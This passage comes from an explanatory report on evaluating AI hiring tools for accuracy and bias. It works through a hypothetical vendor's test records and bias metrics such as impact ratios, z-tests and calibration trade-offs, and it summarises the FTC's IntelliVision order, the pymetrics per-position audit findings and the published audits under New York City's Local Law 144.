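From the phrase "internal testing", the chain can at least tell that Pellworth tested its own product. A fuller record would name who designed the test, who ran it, who reviewed it and who paid for it. Outside testers have less reason to make the product look good, but TAIRC cautions that independence "does not repair a weak evaluation design". An outsider can also choose the wrong data or metric.

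*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Differences in settings could explain much of this without any dishonesty, but a buyer with a single score can't tell whether another organisation's score would be higher or lower.

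The failures are often the most useful part of a record. If Pellworth records only that its tool got 5 of 50 applications wrong, the chain can't know whether the five share a feature it could work around, such as a career break. Pellworth should also record what it did about the failures and how the corrected version performed on new cases. Rerunning the original 50 would prove little, because the engineers may have fixed the tool only for those five applications.

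Finally, the vendor should keep enough material for someone else to repeat the test: the inputs, outputs, settings, grading rules and code. Without any of this material, the chain can't check the vendor's results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Stored results for individual cases also let an outsider recalculate the scores and their uncertainty. This may be necessary because NIST researchers warned in February 2026 that some ways of computing benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty.

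Here is what Pellworth's record might look like if tool B from the earlier table were its own product:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool puts forward the store manager applicants whom recruiters judge suitable |
| System | Version 4.2, with instructions and threshold attached |
| Data | 1,000 applications from June, kept away from the engineers |
| Result | 900 correct decisions (88–92%); 60 of 100 suitable applicants put forward (50–69%) |
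| Pass mark | Recall of at least 70%, set on 2 April |
| Testers | Pellworth's quality team, with two outside recruiters judging suitability |
| Failures | 22 of the 40 missed applicants had career breaks |
| Fix and retest | Revised instructions; 81 of 104 suitable applicants put forward (69–85%) in a new set of 1,000 |
| Stored material | All inputs, outputs, recruiter judgments and code |

The brochure's 90% is in there, and it comes from a test that the product failed.

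### What the FTC ordered IntelliVision to document

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about the accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias of its facial recognition unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Under the order, this testing must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field, qualified people must conduct and evaluate it objectively, and experts must generally accept it as a way to get accurate and reliable results.

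IntelliVision must also document all such testing. The records must include the dates and results of every test, the method, the source and number of images and of different people in them, any techniques used to alter the images, and, where applicable, demographic information and skin tone. The company must also record any information that "calls into question or contradicts the results", which makes selective reporting much harder. It must create these records for 15 years and keep each one for five years.

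The order has gaps as a template for buyers. Its list omits the software version, a pass mark and the uncertainty in the results, though a thorough account of the method might cover some of these. The "qualified persons" may be the company's own employees. The records are for the FTC, which can demand them on ten days' notice, rather than for customers. The order proposed for Workado went further on disclosure by requiring the company to state the evidence behind each claim on the product's web pages.

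The order binds only IntelliVision, generally for 20 years, and the FTC put the maximum penalty at $51,744 per violation. But *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, suggested that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could use the case as a model.

The FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*, listed nothing after the final order as of January 2026, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed the order as in force in June. The FTC has, however, been reviewing its older AI orders at the White House's request. In December 2025 it cancelled one against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate product reviews. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency said that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation, but that it would continue to act against companies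 that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. The IntelliVision order seems less likely to be cancelled, because the case is of that kind and because Ferguson, who had opposed the Rytr order from the start, voted for this one.

### Trade secrets and secret test questions

Vendors have reasonable objections to handing over a complete record. Pellworth's scoring instructions are a large part of what it sells, and an applicant who obtained them could write a CV to match. The test data contain real people's employment histories. Published test questions could also end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil them for future use.

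These are reasons to vary the detail by reader. TAIRC suggests confidential annexes, controlled testing environments, independent assessors and narrow audit rights, and argues that "proprietary" should affect how a vendor discloses something but "should not end the inquiry". For Pellworth, the division might be:

| Reader | What Pellworth provides |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The claim, version, test date, type and number of cases, counts, intervals and who ran the test |
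| A buyer, under a confidentiality agreement | Also the pass mark, results by job and group, failures, retests and a few sample cases |
| An independent assessor, on Pellworth's premises | Also the full instructions, test cases, outputs and code |

Pellworth could probably say whether it tested 50 applications or 1,000 without revealing a trade secret. A vendor that refuses to disclose even this number is probably protecting something other than its technology.

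This arrangement makes the chain rely on an assessor's word for the most detailed material, so it matters who chooses the assessor. The chain can also keep test questions secret from Pellworth. According to TAIRC, the White House budget office advises federal agencies to run ongoing evaluations with their own data, which should resemble the data they will use in practice and which the vendor should not have access to. The chain could set aside 200 past applications, have its recruiters judge them, remove the names and contact details, and then run the tool on them itself. If the tool got 180 right, the interval would be about 85% to 93%, narrower than the one from Pellworth's 50.

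## How bias is measured and reported

In May, Pellworth's tool put forward 30% of the women and 40% of the men who applied for warehouse jobs. The supermarket chain will want to know whether that gap is large, whether chance could explain it, and whether equally suitable women and men were equally likely to be put forward. Each question needs a different measurement, and the tool can do well on one and badly on another.

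### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

For women applying to the warehouse, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. New York City's audits of hiring tools use the same ratio.

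The rule is only a rule of thumb. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap might not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

The impact ratio can also make a disparity look small when a tool selects almost everyone. If Pellworth put forward 96% of men and 88% of women, the ratio would be 0.92, but women would be three times as likely as men to be rejected.

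The rule's future in American law is uncertain. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to an employer's likely intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The statute would remain in place, so applicants could still sue over a disparate impact and the chain would still have reason to calculate the ratio.

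### Whether chance could explain the gap

Suppose two groups of 200 people apply for a job, and a tool selects 100 from the first and 70 from the second. The impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. The pooled two-proportion z-test measures how surprising such a gap would be if the tool really selected both groups at the same rate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone combined. Here p is 170 ÷ 400, or 0.425, and z is 0.15 ÷ 0.0494, or about 3.0. If there were no underlying difference, a gap this large in either direction would appear about once in 400 tests. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about once in 20 tests.

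Now suppose each group has only 20 people, and the tool selects 10 from one and 7 from the other. The ratio is still 0.70, but z is about 0.96, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. If a report gives the ratio without the counts, the chain can't tell which of these two situations applies.

An interval for the ratio is often more informative than z. These use a standard method that works with the logarithm of the ratio:

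| Selected in each group | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 and 70 of 200 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| 10 of 20 and 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.33 to 1.47 |
| 25,000 of 50,000 and 24,500 of 50,000 | 0.98 | 3.2 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The result for the groups of 20 is compatible with both a severe disadvantage and a sizeable advantage for the second group, so a vendor that tests 40 people and reports "no significant difference" has learned very little. The groups of 50,000 have the highest z of the three even though the gap is only one percentage point, so a high z doesn't mean a large gap.

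For Pellworth's warehouse figures, z is about 3.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless many of the applications came from the same people.

### Error rates and calibration by group

Selection rates take no account of who was suitable for the job. If Pellworth has a trustworthy judgment of that, it can calculate two error rates for each group:

false positive rate = unsuitable people put forward ÷ all unsuitable people

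false negative rate = suitable people rejected ÷ all suitable people

It can also check calibration by group. If Pellworth presents a score of 70 as a 70% chance of being suitable, about 70% of the women and about 70% of the men with that score should turn out to be suitable. For a yes/no decision, a related check is whether the people put forward are equally likely to be suitable in each group.

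All of these sound like reasonable definitions of fairness, but a tool generally can't satisfy them all if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable people. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply. In group A 50 are suitable, and in group B 20 are, perhaps because fewer people in group B have had the chance to get the relevant experience. The tool uses one threshold for group A, and Pellworth tries three for group B:

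| Group and threshold | Suitable people put forward | Unsuitable people put forward | Selection rate | False negative rate | False positive rate | Share of those put forward who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| B, medium | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| B, low | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 36% |
| B, high | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 10% | 60% | 2.5% | 80% |

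The medium threshold gives both groups the same error rates, but the impact ratio is 0.64 and a recruiter would find that half of the people put forward from group B are unsuitable. The low threshold equalises the selection rates and doubles group B's false positive rate. With the high threshold, a recommendation is equally reliable for both groups, but the tool rejects 12 of the 20 suitable people in group B. (The thresholds are for illustration. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars American employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex.)

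A better tool would shrink these conflicts, but only a perfect one would remove them. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a short argument for this. Let p be the share of suitable people in a group, x the average score of its unsuitable members and y the average score of its suitable members, with scores running from 0 to 1. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of suitable people, so:

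(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and unsuitable people also have the same average score in both groups. Then the left side of the last equation is the same for both groups, but the right side is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Both averages can match only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, with every unsuitable person scoring 0 and every suitable person scoring 1.

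A vendor therefore has to state which criterion it chose and why. For a first screening of job applicants, the false negative rate seems the most important, because recruiters will review the applicants the tool selects but probably not those it rejects. Selection rates are more practical, since Pellworth can calculate them without deciding who was suitable.

### Tests with matched inputs

Figures from real applicants reflect both the tool's behaviour and differences between the applicants. In a matched-input test, the tester gives the tool versions of the same application that differ only in a name or another signal of group membership.

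Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 language models. They wrote pairs of fictitious applications for about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts in the US. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

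The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs, both got the same answer. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The usual test for such data, McNemar's, uses only the pairs with different answers. If b and c are the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

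For 953 and 443 this gives about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-named applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024 and almost nothing in 2026. A bias test of one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor. Gao and colleagues used one short prompt throughout, so Pellworth's own instructions might produce a different gap.

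Language models sometimes give different answers to the same input. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the rate at which this happens the noise floor, and cite a clinical AI agent that acted differently in 8.7% of repeated runs. If changing the name on a CV alters 9% of Pellworth's decisions and rerunning the same CV alters 8%, the name probably didn't cause most of the changes in the first test. But random changes should favour each group about equally, so Pellworth should report how many changes favoured each group as well as the total.

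Young and Matthews gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same medical cases with patients of different races and sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, about 69 would be expected to look significant by chance. But an earlier, smaller part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. A vendor that reports "no significant bias" should state the smallest gap its test could have detected.

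A matched-input test also depends on whether the model recognises the group each input is meant to represent. Keita and colleagues checked this by asking models to identify the group for each CV. Four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but identified the White versions in only 8% of answers, mostly because they replied that they couldn't tell. A single name can also suggest other traits, such as class or age. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reduces this problem by using 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

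Including a CV with no name helps. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one model rated a weak CV lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while another rated a strong CV higher with either. Comparing only men's and women's names would have missed both effects.

These tests detect only a reaction to the signal itself, which is their main limitation. Suppose Pellworth's tool marks down every CV with a career break, and more women than men have one. Changing the name from Emily to Ryan would not change the score, so the tool would pass, but it would still put fewer women forward. The chain needs selection rates from real applicants to detect this, and a test that compares matched CVs with and without the career break to find the cause.

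### Question sets on stereotypes

Developers often report a model's score on a benchmark of questions about stereotypes. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) follows a common design. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer them, for example: "A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old were in the phone shop. Who was bad with technology?" The only correct answer is "unknown". Other questions supply the missing fact, and the tester checks whether the model uses it or relies on the stereotype instead.

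For the questions with missing information, the usual score is:

bias score = (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown" − 1) × share of answers other than "unknown"

The score runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no lean. If a model answers "unknown" to 80 questions out of 100, gives the stereotyped answer to 15 and the opposite answer to 5, its score is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. A model that always answers "unknown" scores a perfect 0. But Pellworth's tool has to give every applicant a score, so its model can't avoid a judgment by answering "unknown".

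Evidence suggests that these benchmarks predict bias in real use poorly. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of three tasks by Sorokovikova and colleagues, which found negligible bias in benchmark answers and the most pronounced bias in salary negotiation advice. The benchmarks also give conflicting results. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found that several widely used methods ranked the same models differently for bias.

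Differences in bias between models can also depend on the test language. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), ten models' average stereotype scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.552 in English, but only from 0.510 to 0.521 in other languages. A buyer who needs a model for another language might gain almost nothing by choosing one for its English score.

A very bad score is still worth knowing about, and benchmarks let developers easily check whether a new version has become worse. But if Pellworth passes on the model developer's good score, the chain should give it little weight.

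### Comparing open-ended answers

Pellworth's assistant also writes summaries of applicants, for which a selection rate can't be calculated. A tester can instead have it summarise matched CVs and compare the wording, for instance by counting adjectives that suggest warmth or competence. The tester has to allow for words that the assistant copied from the CVs. When Keita and colleagues removed the descriptive words that they had added to the CVs, the difference in warmth between the female and male versions shrank sharply.

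Word counts also can't show whether the difference would affect anyone's chances. Pellworth could test this more directly by taking 300 pairs of summaries, removing names and pronouns, and asking recruiters which applicant in each pair they would rather interview. If the name on the CV made no difference, each version should be chosen about 150 times. If recruiters chose the male version 180 times, z would be about 3.5.

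Finding no bias in one kind of output doesn't show that another kind is unbiased. Keita and colleagues tested five models, each in two recruiting roles, and in all ten combinations the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The same models' job recommendations tilted only slightly towards management for men. Pellworth should therefore test the assistant's summaries separately from the scores.

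### Bias that enters through the target

All the measures so far depend on the system being built to predict the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients, so the software gave them lower scores than their health warranted.

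The researchers found this by comparing patients with the same score, among whom the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

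*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs could have found it accurate for both groups. Error rates and calibration would not have revealed the problem, because the auditor would have calculated both against cost.

The same thing can happen in hiring. If Pellworth trained a tool to predict which applicants store managers would rate highly, and some managers underrated older workers, the tool would learn to underrate them too. Its error rates might look excellent when measured against the managers' ratings. Pellworth could check for this as the 2019 study did, by taking older and younger workers whom the tool had scored equally and comparing them on a more direct measure of their work, such as orders packed correctly per hour.

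*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this problem label bias and recommends checking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for what matters. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want audits to identify who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered.

### What a complete bias report lists

In addition to the version, dates and other details that any test record needs, a bias report should include:

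- what the system predicts, and why that is a fair stand-in for what the buyer wants
- the fairness criterion and pass mark, and the reasons for choosing them
- the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, for each job, and how many applicants did not state their group
- impact ratios, with z or an interval
- false positive and false negative rates by group, and who judged suitability
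- calibration by group, if the system gives scores
- matched-input results, with the signals used, the rate of change on reruns and the smallest detectable gap
- results for intersecting groups, age and disability
- less biased alternatives the vendor considered
- results before and after any mitigation

Intersecting groups matter because separate figures for sex and age can conceal a large gap. In this invented example, the tool selects 40% of women, 40% of men, 40% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones:

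| Age | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| 40 and over | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for both sex and age, but older women are selected at only 60% of the rate of younger women. Splitting applicants this finely soon produces very small groups, so the vendor may need to combine several months of data.

Age and disability deserve more attention than they usually get. Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of hiring experiments with human employers, which found that discrimination against older and disabled applicants was at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. Deleting dates of birth doesn't hide age, because a graduation year reveals it. For disability, selection rates may be of little use, since many applicants don't disclose a disability and disabilities differ greatly. Tests with matched inputs can partly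 make up for this. In one experiment that Keita and colleagues describe, GPT-4 ranked a CV with disability-related awards lower than an otherwise identical CV without them.

To report on alternatives, Pellworth would run other versions of the tool on the same applications. Its results for warehouse jobs might look like this:

| Version | Suitable applicants put forward (of 200) | Impact ratio for women |
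|---|---|---|
| 4.2, as sold | 150 | 0.75 |
| Career breaks ignored | 152 | 0.86 |
| Forklift licences ignored | 128 | 0.93 |

Ignoring career breaks reduces the gap here without missing any more of the suitable people, so Pellworth would struggle to justify selling the version that counts them. Ignoring forklift licences reduces the gap further but misses more of the suitable people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily the chain can train new staff to drive a forklift.

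This table is particularly important under American law. Even if an employer shows that a selection practice is job-related, an applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to demand specific evidence of such an alternative, and a vendor's own comparison could supply it. Vendors may therefore prefer not to make or share one. The National Law Review suggested that employers run such analyses through their lawyers, because they could otherwise be disclosed in litigation.

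Results after mitigation should cover every group and every measure in the original report, since a change that helps one group can harm another. When Pellworth revised its instructions for store manager jobs, the tool found a larger share of the suitable applicants, but the retest figures were not broken down by group. If most of the additional applicants were men, the revision made the tool more accurate but widened the gap between men and women.

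## What published bias audits missed in hiring

A vendor can test every model for bias before release, bring in outside auditors and publish good results, and still miss large gaps in particular jobs. That appears to have happened at pymetrics, which screens job applicants for large employers using online games.

### How pymetrics checked for bias

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics screens job applicants. Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, risk-taking and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish between the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role and that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers are likely to reject the others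 without reading their applications.

The models never see a name or a CV, but groups can still differ in how they play the games. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote, "we proactively debias each of our algorithms". *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports that the company said it checked models against the four-fifths rule before use and retrained them until one passed. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes how the company also looked for group differences in the individual measurements from each game and released its testing software, audit-AI, for anyone to use.

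In 2020 a Northeastern University team audited this process in a study that pymetrics funded. The team mainly wanted to know whether the source code applied the four-fifths rule as the company's documentation described, according to the project page *Algorithm Audits*. The auditors inspected seven models and found that the training process did constrain them to avoid adverse impact. The published paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, lists four university researchers and four pymetrics employees as authors.

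This was useful evidence about the vendor's procedure, and more than most vendors offer. But a model can pass a check on the data available during training and still fail with real applicants if they differ from the people in that data. Researchers at pymetrics also examined real outcomes and found no gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law, but they reported only totals across all the positions and employers in their data.

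### Results for each position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule and agrees with the vendor's own analysis.

The researchers then tested each position separately, because the US guidelines apply the rule to one job at a time. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the rule and the gap was statistically significant. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. Because they ran many tests, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false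 alarms.

| Group | Recommended overall | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of those tested.

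The last column shows that a quarter of Black applicants' applications, 39,986 in all, went to positions where the models recommended Black applicants at a much lower rate than the most recommended group. It doesn't mean that the models wrongly rejected all of those applications. If the rates at those positions had been equal, the models would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 115,317 applications went to such positions, and the shortfall was 29,320.

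Differences by sex alone were small, with 1.75% of positions showing adverse impact against women and one position showing it against men. Results were worse when race and sex were considered together. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions that showed adverse impact against Black women.

### How combining jobs hides a gap

In this invented example, a vendor screens 200 people from each of two groups for two jobs:

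| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.78 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs combined | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance (z is about 3.5 for the warehouse and 2.9 for finance). But both groups have an overall selection rate of 60%, so the combined figures show no gap, even though group A applicants are at a disadvantage in finance.

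Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers themselves, explains the pymetrics result with an example much like this one, in which opposite gaps cancel out. Yet only four positions in the data showed adverse impact against White applicants. It seems likely that the hundreds of positions with small gaps or none did more to hide the large gaps in 82 positions than cancellation did.

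Combining results from different jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose the selection rate is 80% for both groups in one job and 20% for both in another. If group A sends 150 applications to the first job and 50 to the second, and group B does the reverse, the overall rates are 65% and 35%, a ratio of 0.54. A vendor with a bad overall figure might therefore have a good explanation, but it would need results by job to show it.

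Grouping similar jobs didn't solve the problem at pymetrics. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions into broad occupations such as management or sales, the average ratios for Black and Asian applicants stayed above 0.8 in every group except architecture and engineering. Pellworth should therefore give the supermarket chain separate figures for warehouse workers, checkout staff and store managers, preferably calculated only from the chain's own applicants.

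### What the pymetrics data cannot settle

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race, often because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated the total harm, since they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race. That is reasonable for the totals, but the selection rates could be wrong in either direction if applicants who stated their race played the assessment games differently from those who didn't.

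The study also doesn't establish why the gaps arose. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the paper contains no causal evidence, but she guesses that behaviour in the games stands in for race. One game has people pop balloons to measure their appetite for risk, and a person living in poverty may have good reason to be more cautious than someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspects that the models reflect the make-up of each client's current workforce, since pymetrics trains them on existing employees.

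The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so they couldn't calculate error rates by group or say whether a fairer model would have worked equally well. Adverse impact is enough to start an investigation under US law but doesn't by itself make a practice illegal. Some of the positions may not have been subject to US law, because London was the most common city in the data.

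The results may not apply to tools that read CVs, such as Pellworth's. But they show that a good overall ratio is poor evidence that the gaps in individual jobs are small.

### Rejection by several employers at once

The data also showed a problem that no audit of a single employer could detect. Of the applicants who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation for any of them. As a rough comparison, the models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so four independent decisions at that rate would all be rejections only about 3% of the time (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the actual positions. For every number of applications, the share of applicants rejected from all their positions was higher than that baseline.

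Pymetrics stores a person's results and reuses them for 330 days, so someone who applies to two employers in that time gets two decisions based on the same games. Forty-two models also served positions at more than one company. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, rejections followed the pattern expected if the firms decided independently.

The researchers asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but people don't apply for every job. With a more realistic range of jobs, an applicant needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

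The chain could ask Pellworth how many other employers in the area use the same model and whether scores carry over between them. The answers wouldn't affect the chain's impact ratio, but they would matter a lot to someone looking for warehouse work in a town where every large warehouse uses Pellworth.

### What New York City's law requires

New York City was the first place to require published bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates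 may request an alternative process. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

For a tool that selects people, the auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor must report the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability.

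Using the median can make an audit's result irrelevant to how an employer uses the scores. Suppose half of the female applicants and half of the male applicants score above the chain's median of 55, but the chain interviews only those who score above 75. If 10% of the women and 20% of the men score that high, the audit would report a ratio of 1.00, while the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's would be 0.50.

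The definition of a covered tool also leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, it applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that describes the score as one of several equally weighted factors may decide that it needs no audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) use the title phrase to describe the result. When an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law or concluded that the law doesn't apply. They found only 13 distinct audit reports.

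### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. The city kept no central collection, and employers posted them on careers pages, in privacy policies and elsewhere. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for a particular tool and position as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

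Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants. The law lets an auditor combine such data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington about tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include some of the same underlying results. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for.

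The law permits the same kind of pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. The city's official guidance gives an example in which a vendor provides the auditor with data from multiple employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the example calculation appears to merge all of it.

Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law permits when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. The law doesn't specify what test data should look like. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. Random scores will give every group about the same result however the tool treats real people, so these audits didn't test the tool for bias. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

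In 53% of the audits, at least one published ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. Some vendors and auditors made much broader claims than their data supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version gave no applicant counts by group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

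### How missing demographic data affect the result

In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that race or sex was missing for some applicants. The law requires a count of these people but lets the auditor leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be lowest if the tool had rejected all of them and highest if it had selected all of them:

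s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Dividing both limits by the rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose that Pellworth's tool put forward 400 of 800 White applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants for a job, and that another 100 applicants did not state their race. The reported ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.90. The possible range depends on what the auditor assumes about the 100 (the White rate stays at 50% throughout):

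| Assumption about the 100 applicants | Selection rate for Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All of them could be Black | 30% to 63% | 0.60 to 1.27 |
| 20 are Black, the same share as among known applicants | 41% to 50% | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Any of them could be Black, and the tool put forward 50 of the 100 | 36% to 56% | 0.72 to 1.12 |

Gerchick and colleagues analyzed the published audits that gave the number of applicants whose demographics were unknown. Under the first assumption, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

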